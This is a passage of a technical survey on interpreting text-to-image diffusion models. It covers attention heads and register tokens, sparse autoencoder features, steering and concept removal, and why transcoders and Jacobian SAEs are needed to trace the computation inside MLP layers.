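Li and colleagues tested part of this account in normal generation by pruning 288 of the 1,440 heads during the last 80 percent of the denoising steps. They chose the heads in three ways. HPSv3 is a successor to the preference model HPS-v2.

| Heads removed | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| Strongest readers of the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
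| Strongest readers of the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| Random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Removing the heads that attend most to the prompt lowered the GenEval score by 0.6 points, compared with 6.5 points for the heads that attend most to the template. This agrees with the transplant result and is based on 553 prompts instead of a few pairs. Removing a fifth of the heads for four fifths of the steps also reduces the computation in joint attention by 16 percent. The team kept all the heads in the early steps because those steps are more sensitive and settle the object's identity. The experiment therefore shows that the heads that attend most to the prompt are nearly dispensable in later steps, but it didn't test how much they matter in the early ones.

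Although the template ranking deliberately selects important heads, random removal does worst, probably because it silences some of a third group, which Li and colleagues call rendering heads. These attend almost entirely from image tokens to other image tokens and keep the picture spatially coherent. Silencing even a small fraction of them turned the output into a mosaic of unrelated patches. A head that attends heavily to text has little attention left for image tokens, so both text rankings tend to spare rendering heads, while a random fifth of all heads will include about a fifth of them. The collapse to 51.3 is evidence that rendering heads matter, and it doesn't weaken the case for the template readers.

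The other Li and colleagues, who located the sinks in FLUX.1, also tested Z-Image. Removing the most sink-dominated heads did more harm than removing heads at random. But they removed only 50 heads, which may be too few to break up the picture.

### Registers in other generators

Parts of the Qwen-Image result carry over to other models that use chat templates. In FLUX.2, Li and colleagues found that 33 template tokens took 92 percent of the attention from image to text, spread over words of the system message instead of concentrated on one marker. In Krea-2-Turbo, which has only single-stream blocks, the share was 67 percent. In both models, transplanting heads gave results consistent with those from Qwen-Image. The team reports the masking test only for Qwen-Image, so the evidence for the two-block route comes from one model. Ge and colleagues found that the colour of a reference image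 reached a new picture in FLUX.2 through the text tokens, which gives the general idea some independent support.

FLUX.1 has no chat template, but it has registers of another kind: image tokens with unusually long vectors that attract a great deal of attention. Jamal, Tan and colleagues described them in FLUX.1[schnell] and PixArt-Σ in *Diffusion Transformers Use Sink Registers* (2025). They emerge mainly in the middle layers, according to the survey by Su and colleagues. Li and colleagues call these registers passive, unlike the template tokens, which they think take part in conditioning on the prompt.

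Tokens with long vectors that receive heavy attention may not store useful information. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* links such tokens to damaged information about the local patch. Masking them didn't improve the pictures, but adding dedicated register tokens did. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) also found that added registers were important for generation quality in models that work on pixels instead of a compressed latent.

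In their sink comparison, Li and colleagues added a register to FLUX.1, training one extra token among the image tokens while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Scores rose slightly, from 67.1 to 68.9 on GenEval and from 83.7 to 84.0 on DPG-Bench. The new token became the most attended one in only 0.5 percent of heads, and the existing sinks stayed nearly as dominant as before. If the gain is real, it is very unlikely to come from replacing those sinks.

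### Why the sinks of Stable Diffusion 3 were dispensable

Wu and Summa deleted the most attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 without measurably worsening the match between picture and prompt. In Qwen-Image, the most attended text tokens help preserve the object. The studies differ in several ways, and neither team ran the other's test, so the apparent contradiction may not be real.

The tokens may be of different kinds. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5 and has no chat template, and it is unknown which text tokens Wu and Summa deleted. If many were padding, their result would resemble what Toker and colleagues found in FLUX.1, where pictures generated from the words alone looked different but matched the prompt as well as those generated from the full text. When Wu and Summa deleted only sinks at text positions, the match to the prompt likewise showed no clear change,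 but the pictures changed more than when they deleted only sinks at image positions (an LPIPS of 0.160 against 0.037).

The interventions also cut different connections. Wu and Summa stopped other tokens from reading a sink in at most three layers, whereas the masking test in Qwen-Image stopped the template tokens from acquiring content, which affects every later layer. The depth of the intervention also matters. Copying only the heads of the middle forty blocks of Qwen-Image hardly changed the apple, so deleting a sink at a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3 might leave the object unchanged even if both models worked the same way.

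The Stable Diffusion 3 experiments also used 20 denoising steps, which gave the model many chances to recover, whereas the masking test allowed none. Wu and Summa did try deleting sinks only in the first fifth of the steps, where attention to them is strongest, and CLIP-T changed by just +0.0006. That test used 32 prompts and left the remaining steps intact, so the model could still have recovered.

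Differences in scoring probably explain less. CLIP-T may miss wrong counts, positions or colours, but it would very likely detect an apple that turned into a banana or a portrait, so Wu and Summa can't have missed many such failures. The 6.5-point loss in Qwen-Image came from an experiment that removed whole heads instead of single tokens and used GenEval's own scoring, which checks counts, positions and colours.

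Heavily attended tokens most plausibly serve different functions in the two models, though the evidence doesn't rule out that Stable Diffusion 3 just has more ways to compensate for a missing token. Deleting the five template tokens from the image tokens' attention in Qwen-Image, at one middle layer and over a full run, would most closely match the Stable Diffusion 3 experiment. If the apples still appeared, most of the apparent disagreement would come from the choice of intervention.

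## What sparse autoencoders have found in image generators

The experiments on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 moved, blocked or deleted whole vectors. If swapping a patch's vector turns an apple into a banana, the vector evidently affects which object appears, but it may also encode colour, position and lighting, and the swap changes all of these at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the vector into features, so that a researcher can see which are active at a patch and change one without changing the others.

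### How an SAE splits up a vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts a vector $x$ into a longer list $s$, the sparse code, which has one entry for each feature:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature $f_\rho$, a learned direction as long as $x$, by its entry in the code and adds up the results:

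$$\hat x = b + \sum_\rho s_\rho f_\rho$$

The matrices, features and offsets $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ come from training. The dictionary usually has several times more features than the vector has dimensions, because a network can apparently represent more concepts than it has dimensions if few of those concepts occur together. Researchers call this superposition.

Nobody tells the SAE what its features should mean. Training only rewards it for rebuilding the vector accurately from a sparse code. One common loss, which Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use for an image classifier's relative, the encoder CLIP, is

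$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_\rho |s_\rho|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises active features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction of the vector less accurate.

Suppose a patch holds the vector (3, 4), and the dictionary contains features for redness (1, 0), car (0, 1) and red car (0.6, 0.8). Three units of redness plus four of car rebuild the vector exactly, and so do five units of red car. The sparsity penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first solution and $5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the combined feature. The code then contains a single red car feature, even though the network may have handled the colour and the object separately.

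Most SAEs for image generators use a different method, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. If $k = 1$ and the dictionary has no red-car feature, the best copy of (3, 4) is (0, 4). The redness disappears from the code and becomes part of the reconstruction error. BatchTopK, a variant used in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), keeps the largest entries across a batch of vectors, so complicated patches can have more active features than plain ones. Many teams also add a loss term to revive "dead" features, which never become active.

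An SAE processes each token's vector separately, with the same dictionary for every patch, so it has access to the exchange between tokens only through its effects on each vector. The SAE's features also depend on which vectors it is trained on. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) uses the update that a whole transformer block makes to the residual stream, $\Delta = h^{\text{out}} - h^{\text{in}}$. In the model it studies, SDXL Turbo, each such block contains ten MLP layers as well as self-attention among patches and cross-attention to the text, so a feature of the update can come from any of these.

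### How a feature gets its label

A newly learned feature is identified only by a number. To find out what it represents, researchers collect the pictures in which it is most active, mark the patches where it is active, and look for something those patches have in common. For instance, feature 4977 in one block of SDXL Turbo responds to the texture of tiger fur.

Labelling thousands of features requires automation. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues gave the vision-language model GPT-4o five pictures in which the feature was inactive, nine with steadily rising activation and the five with the highest activation. They also gave it copies of the pictures in the last two groups with only the active regions visible. Its labels included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". This method worked for one of the four blocks they studied. In the other three, where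 features had subtler effects, they found the labels unsatisfactory.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, labeled features using image-recognition programs instead of language models, which can miscount objects or describe things that aren't there. They generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and had the programs outline and name the objects. They labeled a feature "tree" if its active region and the outline of a tree had an intersection over union (IoU) above 50 percent. The method scales well but suits objects better than styles, which have no outline.

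*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents each feature with a vector instead of a written label. It embeds the patches that activate the feature most strongly in a space shared by images and text, then averages their vectors. A user can then describe a concept in words and retrieve the features whose averages are closest to the description. All these methods assess a feature by where it is active, without examining what activated it.

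### Features in SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on pictures that SDXL Turbo generated from 1.5 million captions in a single denoising step. They chose the four of the model's eleven cross-attention blocks whose removal changed the picture most. They gave each block a dictionary of up to 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers.

The team then tested the features of the first block, which seems to govern composition. Pictures that strongly activated the same feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for pictures that strongly activated the same neuron, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures made from the same prompt. The features were thus fairly specific, but they didn't always respond when their label applied. When the team generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to a feature's label, the feature became active somewhere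 in 60 percent of them, compared with 6 percent for a random baseline. Some of the misses may come from poor labels or from pictures that didn't follow the caption.

In the third test, which was causal, the team ran the model on an empty prompt with only one of the block's features switched on. The resulting pictures had a similarity of 0.19 to the feature's label, close to the 0.21 for the pictures that activated the feature most and well above the 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o wrote the labels without seeing these pictures, so the agreement is good evidence that the labels describe what the features can do.

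A larger experiment transferred features between two runs that started from the same noise, such as one for a cute little pig and one for a cute little bunny. The team took features from the area covered by the pig, added some of them to the bunny run and subtracted some of the bunny's own. For the same amount of visible change, SAE features brought the picture closer to the desired description than single neurons did, over 296 hand-checked examples in nine categories of edit. They also did better than transferring the block's whole update, except at deleting objects. A laptop removed from one place tended to reappear in another, presumably because the prompt still named it and the model could draw on the text again.

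Transferring the whole update, which needs no SAE, was still highly effective. As the number of transferred features grows, the SAE method approaches this baseline, apart from reconstruction error. The advantage of features is that they allow smaller, more selective changes.

The transferred features also suggest what the blocks do. For changes of colour, material, background and style, most came from the last of the four blocks. For other edits, most came from the third. Few came from the composition block, although its features had strong effects when the team tried them by hand. The two runs used the same noise and most of the same prompt, so their compositions were probably similar. If so, counting the features that differ between them would understate that block's importance.

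In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of the image tokens in FLUX.1[schnell], mainly at the last double-stream block. They used images generated in a single step at 256 by 256 pixels. Gemini, a vision-language model, described the pattern in the images that most strongly activated each feature, then judged whether the description fitted individual images. SAE features scored higher than MLP neurons, although a few neurons were exceptionally easy to interpret.

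Steering, which means changing a feature during generation, often had the effect expected from the feature's label, but only if the prompt was already related to it. For example, a feature for anime style changed images for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suspect that later-layer features have little effect unless they fit what the earlier layers have already built. Surkov and colleagues, who trained a smaller SAE at the same depth of FLUX.1, got strong effects by adding a feature to the output of every layer from that point on. This works better for editing but is a less precise experiment, because it no longer tests the feature at one point in the network.

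### Layout early, style later

SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1[schnell] can generate an image in one step, so studying them offers little insight into how features develop across steps. Tinaz and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last step in each of three blocks.

They first tested whether the features reveal the layout before it is visible. At each position, they combined the labels of the most active features and compared them with a noun from the prompt to predict that object's outline. Even during the first step, when the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable, the predictions had a mean IoU of about 26 percent with the objects in the finished picture. That is a rough match, but the block they used has only 8 by 8 positions. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of generation.

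Next, they tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes at every position. The table gives the share of successful edits and, for style edits, the amount of visible change, measured by LPIPS.

| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style moved towards target | LPIPS of style edit |
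|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Chance would put the object in the right quarter 25 percent of the time, so the edits could place the object early on but hardly at all afterwards. The early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones, so the comparison is not quite even. But the late edits were stronger than the middle ones and did no better than chance, and the middle edits already distorted the picture without moving the object. The layout is probably settled by the middle stage.

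The style scores need more caution because an edit counted as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the target at all, which a random change might do about half the time. The average rise, a more informative measure, was 0.021 in the middle stage, compared with 0.007 early and 0.006 late. Early style edits mostly rearranged the picture without giving it the target style, and late ones changed only fine texture.

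Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, found a similar order in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Instead of training a separate SAE for each step, they adjusted the input to a single SAE according to the step $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \big(1 + \text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t)$$

This lets one dictionary represent vectors whose typical size and range change as the noise disappears. The sparse codes changed most abruptly when contours formed, which fits the idea that generation runs from coarse to fine.

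Huang and colleagues also report features for depth and shadow, for whole classes such as eagles, and for parts such as beaks. To find them, they averaged the sparse codes of 1,000 images showing the same thing and looked for tokens with similar codes. This method highlighted beaks, which shows that the codes as a whole contain information about beaks, but not that any single feature represents them.

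### Removing a style or an object

The most demanding practical test is to remove one concept from a generator and leave everything else intact. Cywiński and Deja (*SAeUron*, 2025) ran this test on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. They trained one SAE on a block that strongly affects objects and another on a block that affects style, using vectors from all 50 denoising steps.

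To choose features for a concept $c$, they compared each feature's average activation $\mu_i$ in pictures with and without it, as a share of the activation of all features:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

The method needed one feature for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. Whenever a chosen feature was more active than usual, the method multiplied its activation by a negative number.

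After a style was removed, a classifier no longer recognised it in 96.8 percent of the pictures that should have shown it. The classifier still recognised other styles in 98.7 percent of cases and the objects in 98.1 percent. The three scores averaged 97.9 percent, well above the best competing method's 91.2. Objects were harder to remove, with corresponding scores of 84.2, 90.1 and 76.8 percent. Their average of 83.7 was second to the 94.3 of SalUn, which retrains selected model weights.

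One direction can control a whole style, which is impressive, but the negative multiplier makes this result harder to interpret. Setting a feature to zero would remove its contribution, whereas a negative value pushes the vector the opposite way. Cywiński and Deja needed a multiplier of −30 to suppress cats, frogs and two other kinds of object. Suppressing cats this way doesn't show that the model normally relies on those one or two features to draw them.

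Information about a concept seems to be spread across multiple SAE features. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to recognise objects from a few features. It did best with the highest-scoring features, but it also did much better than chance with the same number of randomly chosen ones. *SAEmnesia* (2025) criticises unsupervised SAE training for distributing single concepts over several features, and adds supervision to counteract this.

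### What steering proves and what it leaves open

Most of these experiments have the same form. At chosen patches $i$, the researcher adds a multiple of one feature to the vector and lets the rest of the network run:

$$x'_i = x_i + a_i f_\rho$$

If the starting noise and the prompt stay the same, any difference between the two pictures must come from the added vector. Steering therefore shows that adding or removing this direction, at this point and with this strength, changes the picture, which a label based on the most active images can't show. Xu and colleagues stress that interpreting a feature does not establish that it can control generation. In their tests on diffusion transformers, a better way of choosing features strengthened the intended change but did not consistently preserve the rest of the picture.

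Steering a feature doesn't show how it became active in an ordinary run. Suppose a feature for glossy red paint is active on the bonnet of a car, and raising it makes the bonnet redder. The redness may have come directly from the token "red", from a neighbouring patch or from the partly formed image of the previous step. An MLP may also have activated the feature by combining redness with the presence of a car. Steering adds the feature's direction by hand, so it bypasses these routes and gives the same result whichever one the model used.

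It also doesn't show which later layers used the feature. Surkov and colleagues measured how much steering a feature changed the pixels where it was active and the pixels elsewhere. For the strongest suppression in the style block, the average change was 125 where the feature was active and 27 elsewhere, on a scale up to 765. In the composition block, the averages were 148 and 116. (The published table labels the two columns the other way round, but the accompanying text supports this reading.) A composition feature's effects evidently spread far beyond the patches where it is active. Later layers must have carried them there, but these measurements don't show which layers or heads did so.

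A failed attempt at steering is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a feature may be relevant even if adding it doesn't change the image. Classifier-free guidance compares a run with the prompt to one without it at each step. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger-fur feature to both runs of SDXL, no tiger fur appeared, because the two effects worked against each other. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked at half the strength. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the U-Net's skip connections, which pass information around the middle block, weaken their edits to that block.

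Tracing an interaction requires linking features at different tokens and layers. Comparing the features active before and after a layer might suggest links, but it doesn't show which features produced which, because the nonlinear MLP in between can combine them. Surkov and colleagues say that larger models call for techniques that capture connections between components and across denoising steps.

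### Features with a distant cause

Labelling methods rely on the assumption that the patches where a feature is active contain what it responds to. Han and colleagues tested this assumption in CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that turns images into vectors and does not generate pictures. They trained an SAE at each layer and traced a feature's activation back through the network to estimate how much each patch of the input image contributed to it.

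One feature seemed to represent despair. In an example image, its most active patch was background floor, but the activation came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere. The feature responded only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch would have labelled it a floor feature or failed to interpret it.

To check the tracing method, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one by one. The feature recovered much faster when they began with the patches the method ranked most important than with the most active patches. This causal ranking helped a little even for features that were active in the expected place.

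The team then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. These non-local features were scarce in the early layers and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14 percent. The sample is small and the judgement is subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. But the increase with depth makes sense, since every attention layer gives a patch more information about the rest of the image.

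The 14 percent figure can't be applied to image generators, because they perform a different task and also receive text. The underlying problem very probably exists in them too, since their patches also exchange information through attention. Surkov and colleagues describe a feature in SDXL Turbo that marks the left border of the main object. A patch can hardly be identified as part of that border without information about its surroundings. In a model with joint attention, a text token could even cause a feature at an image patch, and no heatmap over the image would show that token.

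### Reconstruction error and training choices

An SAE's list of features leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. To measure reconstruction, researchers usually report the share of variance explained, which is 100 percent for a perfect copy.

| Study | Features in dictionary | Active per vector | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | 640 to 5,120 | 5 to 20 | 43 to 79% |
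| Tinaz and colleagues | 5,120 | 10 or 20 | 36 to 78% |
| Cywiński and Deja | 20,480 | 32 on average | 80 to 82% |

Cywiński and Deja's SAEs had the largest dictionaries and the most active features of these SAEs, but their task was easier because the training prompts covered only a limited set of objects and styles. When they trained an SAE on half of the 50 styles, the method removed 99.8 percent of the styles in its training data but only 51 percent of the others. A concept that is rare in an SAE's training pictures may therefore lack a usable feature even if the generator can draw it well.

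The variance that an SAE leaves unexplained can matter for the picture. Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's update with the SAE's reconstruction, using 10 active features out of 5,120. The SAE explained 74 percent of the variance for the composition block, the highest share of the four blocks, yet the picture changed most when that block's update was replaced, with an LPIPS of 0.26. For the middle block, which has less influence on the picture, the SAE explained only 59 percent of the variance, and the LPIPS was 0.16. A high share of explained variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the unexplained part is unimportant. In their edits, Surkov and colleagues added features directly to the original vectors so that the reconstruction error would not affect the results, as did Tinaz and colleagues. Because of this, successful steering is not evidence that the SAE's list of features is complete.

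Huang and colleagues report much closer copies, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 between original and copy. Cosine similarity is not directly comparable with explained variance, and their SAEs had far larger codes, with 73,728 entries and a sparsity setting of 5 percent, which would allow about 3,700 active features per token. On new data, conditioning on the denoising step raised the similarity from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens raised it more, to 0.962, without any conditioning. Conditioning also reduced the squared error by about a fifth, but the sampling did not.

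Shabalin and colleagues give the clearest example of how training choices affect the features. In FLUX.1, a few directions contain most of the variance of the residual stream. When the team trained SAEs on the raw vectors, more than 99 percent of the features were dead and fewer than 1,000 remained. These SAEs still explained over 60 percent of the variance, so by that measure alone they might have passed as a reasonable description of the model. After the team rescaled the vectors so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30 percent of the features were dead.

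They also tried a method that builds its dictionary from actual vectors in the data instead of learning one. Gemini rated its features about as easy to interpret as the SAE's, but they mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's captured objects such as hats and faces. So two dictionaries can break the same layer into different features, and it isn't obvious that the model itself uses either set.

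Some SAE features may not correspond to anything in the model. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge, regardless of the image's content. They suspect TopK training causes this, because an SAE that must use $k$ features but can't find that many meaningful ones may use the rest to reduce its error in arbitrary ways.

Transcoders also have reconstruction error. Mazur and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders with the same architecture on FLUX.1 and report that the transcoders were only as accurate as the SAEs, or slightly more accurate, at a given level of sparsity.

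## Why features before and after a layer do not reveal the computation between them

Suppose a researcher had perfect SAEs for an MLP's input and output vectors, with no reconstruction error and a correct label for every feature. The researcher would know what a token's vector contained before the layer and what the layer added to it, but might not know how the layer computed its output from its input. An invented MLP with two input features and one output feature shows why.

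### Four rules that fit the same features

Let $a$ be 1 if a token's vector contains redness, and let $b$ be 1 if it contains a car. The MLP writes an amount $c$ along an output direction the researcher has labelled "red car". In the data, redness and cars always occur together, so every token has either $a=b=c=1$ or $a=b=c=0$. At least four rules fit these data, and the table gives the value of $c$ under each.

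| Rule | Both present | Neither present | Only $a$ switched off | Only $b$ switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c=a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c=b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $c=(a+b)/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An SAE receives only the vectors, which are the same under all four rules. If it is trained from the same random seed, it learns the same dictionary and produces the same sparse code at every token. It might merge redness and car into one feature because they always occur together, but it would do so whichever rule the MLP followed.

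The rules make different predictions only in cases missing from the data, so someone has to create such a case to tell them apart. With redness switched off and the car left in place, the rules predict 0, 0, 1 and 0.5. The two rules that predict 0 are that the MLP needs both features and that it needs only redness. Switching off the car instead distinguishes between them.

Perfect co-occurrence is an extreme assumption. Real pictures include blue cars and red apples, and at those tokens the rules give different results without any intervention. Researchers could use such exceptions to rule out some candidate rules. But the exceptions may be rare, and an SAE's training objective does not reward accounting for them, because the SAE can reconstruct $c$ equally well whatever produced it.

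### Links that hold for one input

The obvious remedy is to consult the MLP as well as the features. One can measure how fast $c$ changes as $a$ changes, which for the rule $c=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial a} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a+b>1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a+b<1 \end{cases}$$

The slope is 1 at a token with both features and 0 at a token with neither, so a link estimated from the gradient holds only for the input where it was measured. An estimate made at a token with neither feature would not show that adding redness raises $c$ from 0 to 1 when a car is present.

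Ablation measures the full change in $c$ when a feature is removed, rather than a slope, but its result also depends on the input. With both features present, removing either redness or the car lowers $c$ by 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, although the separate effects sum to 2. So there is no natural way to divide $c$ into a share from redness and a share from the car.

A real MLP makes this harder because a feature rarely corresponds to one neuron, meaning one unit in the MLP's middle layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Let $f_a$ be the direction of the input feature, $g_c$ the direction along which one measures the output, and $w_n^{\text{in}}$ and $w_n^{\text{out}}$ the input and output weights of neuron $n$.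 The slope is then

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial a} = \sum_n \big(g_c \cdot w_n^{\text{out}}\big)\;\sigma'(z_n)\;\big(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot f_a\big)$$

Here $z_n$ is the total input to neuron $n$. The two products in brackets are the same for every input, but the factor $\sigma'(z_n)$ can vary. With ReLU, it is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and whether the neuron is active depends on everything else in the token's vector.

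Two neurons are enough to reverse a link. Let $d$ be 1 for a night scene, and suppose

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-2d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+2d-2)$$

By day, only the first neuron responds to redness, so redness raises $c$ with a slope of 1. At night, only the second responds, and redness lowers $c$ with a slope of −1. But $c$ is zero in a night scene without redness, so someone who tested $d$ alone would conclude that $d$ has no effect on $c$.

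*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion for language models. The nonlinearity acts on the MLP's own neurons, which are not guaranteed to align with SAE features. A link from an earlier feature through the MLP can therefore only be a linear approximation for small changes around one input.

### What SAEs can still do

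SAEs can reasonably be defended on the grounds that explaining one picture requires only the links for that picture, which gradients or ablations can supply. In the invented MLP, the slopes from $a$ and $b$ at a token with both features are 1 and 1, 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, depending on the rule, so two measurements are enough to identify which of the four rules applies. Repeating the measurements on many inputs would show when each link holds. These tests of the MLP provide the connections between the readable inputs and outputs that the SAE features supply.

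There may be too many connections between features to read. With 32,000 features on each side of an MLP, there are about a billion possible connections. If only 32 features are active on each side at a given token, 1,024 connections remain, but ordinary SAE training has no loss term that makes most of them weak.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, added such a term. They train two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. The Jacobian $J$ is the table of slopes from each input feature $j$ to each output feature $i$, and the loss penalises large entries in it:

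$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $k$ is the number of features that each SAE keeps active. With $\lambda=0$, training produces two ordinary SAEs. Computing the full Jacobian for a typical batch would involve about a trillion numbers, but the method needs only the $k \times k$ entries for active features, and the paper derives a quick formula for those. Training a pair takes about twice as long as training one standard SAE.

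Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of small language models. The links were much sparser than with ordinary SAEs, while the reconstructions were only slightly worse and the features were about as easy to interpret. The links were much less sparse when the method was applied to a model with random weights, which is some evidence that sparse links reflect structure learned in training. The function between the two sets of features was also approximately linear, so a slope should be a fair guide to larger changes.

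However, the penalty applies to each token separately, and the loss doesn't require a link to keep the same strength across inputs. The penalty also wouldn't identify the rule in the invented MLP. If the rule is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and all features have length 1, separate features for redness and car have slopes that sum to 2. A single merged feature, pointing halfway between them, has a slope of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the penalty would favour it. The resulting link would be correct for the data but wouldn't show whether redness alone is enough.

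### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates the MLP instead of copying the vectors on either side of it. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$ through a wide layer of features, of which only a few are active at once:

$$s = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{out}}\,s + b_{\text{out}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2$ and keeps $s$ sparse, either by adding a sparsity penalty or by keeping only the $k$ largest entries. Ge, Zhu and colleagues compare the equations and show that the loss differs from an SAE's only in its target. Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines when it becomes active, and an output direction, which it adds to the prediction.

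A transcoder can represent the rule $c=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ with one feature. Its input weights are 1 for redness and 1 for the car, its offset is −1, and its output direction is that of $c$. For the other three rules, the input weights would be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, with no offset, so the weights show which rule the transcoder follows.

These weights are also the links to earlier features, and they stay the same for every input. The only thing that still varies is whether the transcoder feature is active. When it is, the contributions add up exactly to $c=1$, with 1 from redness, 1 from the car and −1 from the offset. In an ordinary MLP, the link from redness may pass through hundreds of neurons that switch on and off separately.

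Attention is linear when its weights are held fixed, so links of this kind can also run between tokens. Ge, Zhu and colleagues traced a feature in the language model GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. In a text with nested brackets, an earlier transcoder feature for opening brackets contributed 104, 103 and 314 percent of that feature's activation at three later tokens. The figures exceed 100 percent because other features, mainly one for closing brackets, subtract from the total. On average, 84 percent of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head. This account covers where the information came from, what it was and how a later feature used it, all of which an explanation of a token interaction has to include.

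But a transcoder that can represent the right rule may not find it. In the invented data, all four rules give the same outputs for the same inputs, so a transcoder has no more basis for choosing among them than an SAE does. It has an advantage when the data contain exceptions. Suppose one token in a hundred contains redness without a car, and the MLP correctly gives $c=0$ there. A transcoder that had learned $c=a$ would predict 1 at each such token, and training would correct it. An SAE trained on the outputs would make no error at those tokens, so training would have nothing to correct. If the data contain no exceptions, only an intervention on the original MLP can identify the rule.

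### Tests with a known answer

It is hard to tell whether a dictionary contains a network's real units of computation when those units are unknown. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by building a language model whose units they could specify. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight fixed vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

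The neurons are mostly interpretable. GPT-4o-mini described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the description to judge whether new examples would activate it. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent on neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder to produce the output of the middle MLP, with 8,192 features each. For every true output vector $v_n$, they found the most similar of the learned output directions $r_m$ and averaged the similarities over all $N$ neurons:

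$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_m \cos(v_n, r_m)$$

A perfect dictionary would score 1. The table gives averages over three training runs for five ways of enforcing sparsity. Matryoshka dictionaries, listed last, learn features at several levels of detail.

| Sparsity method | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active features | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active features | 0.464 | 0.709 |
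| TopK, 16 active features | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active features | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active features | 0.365 | 0.559 |

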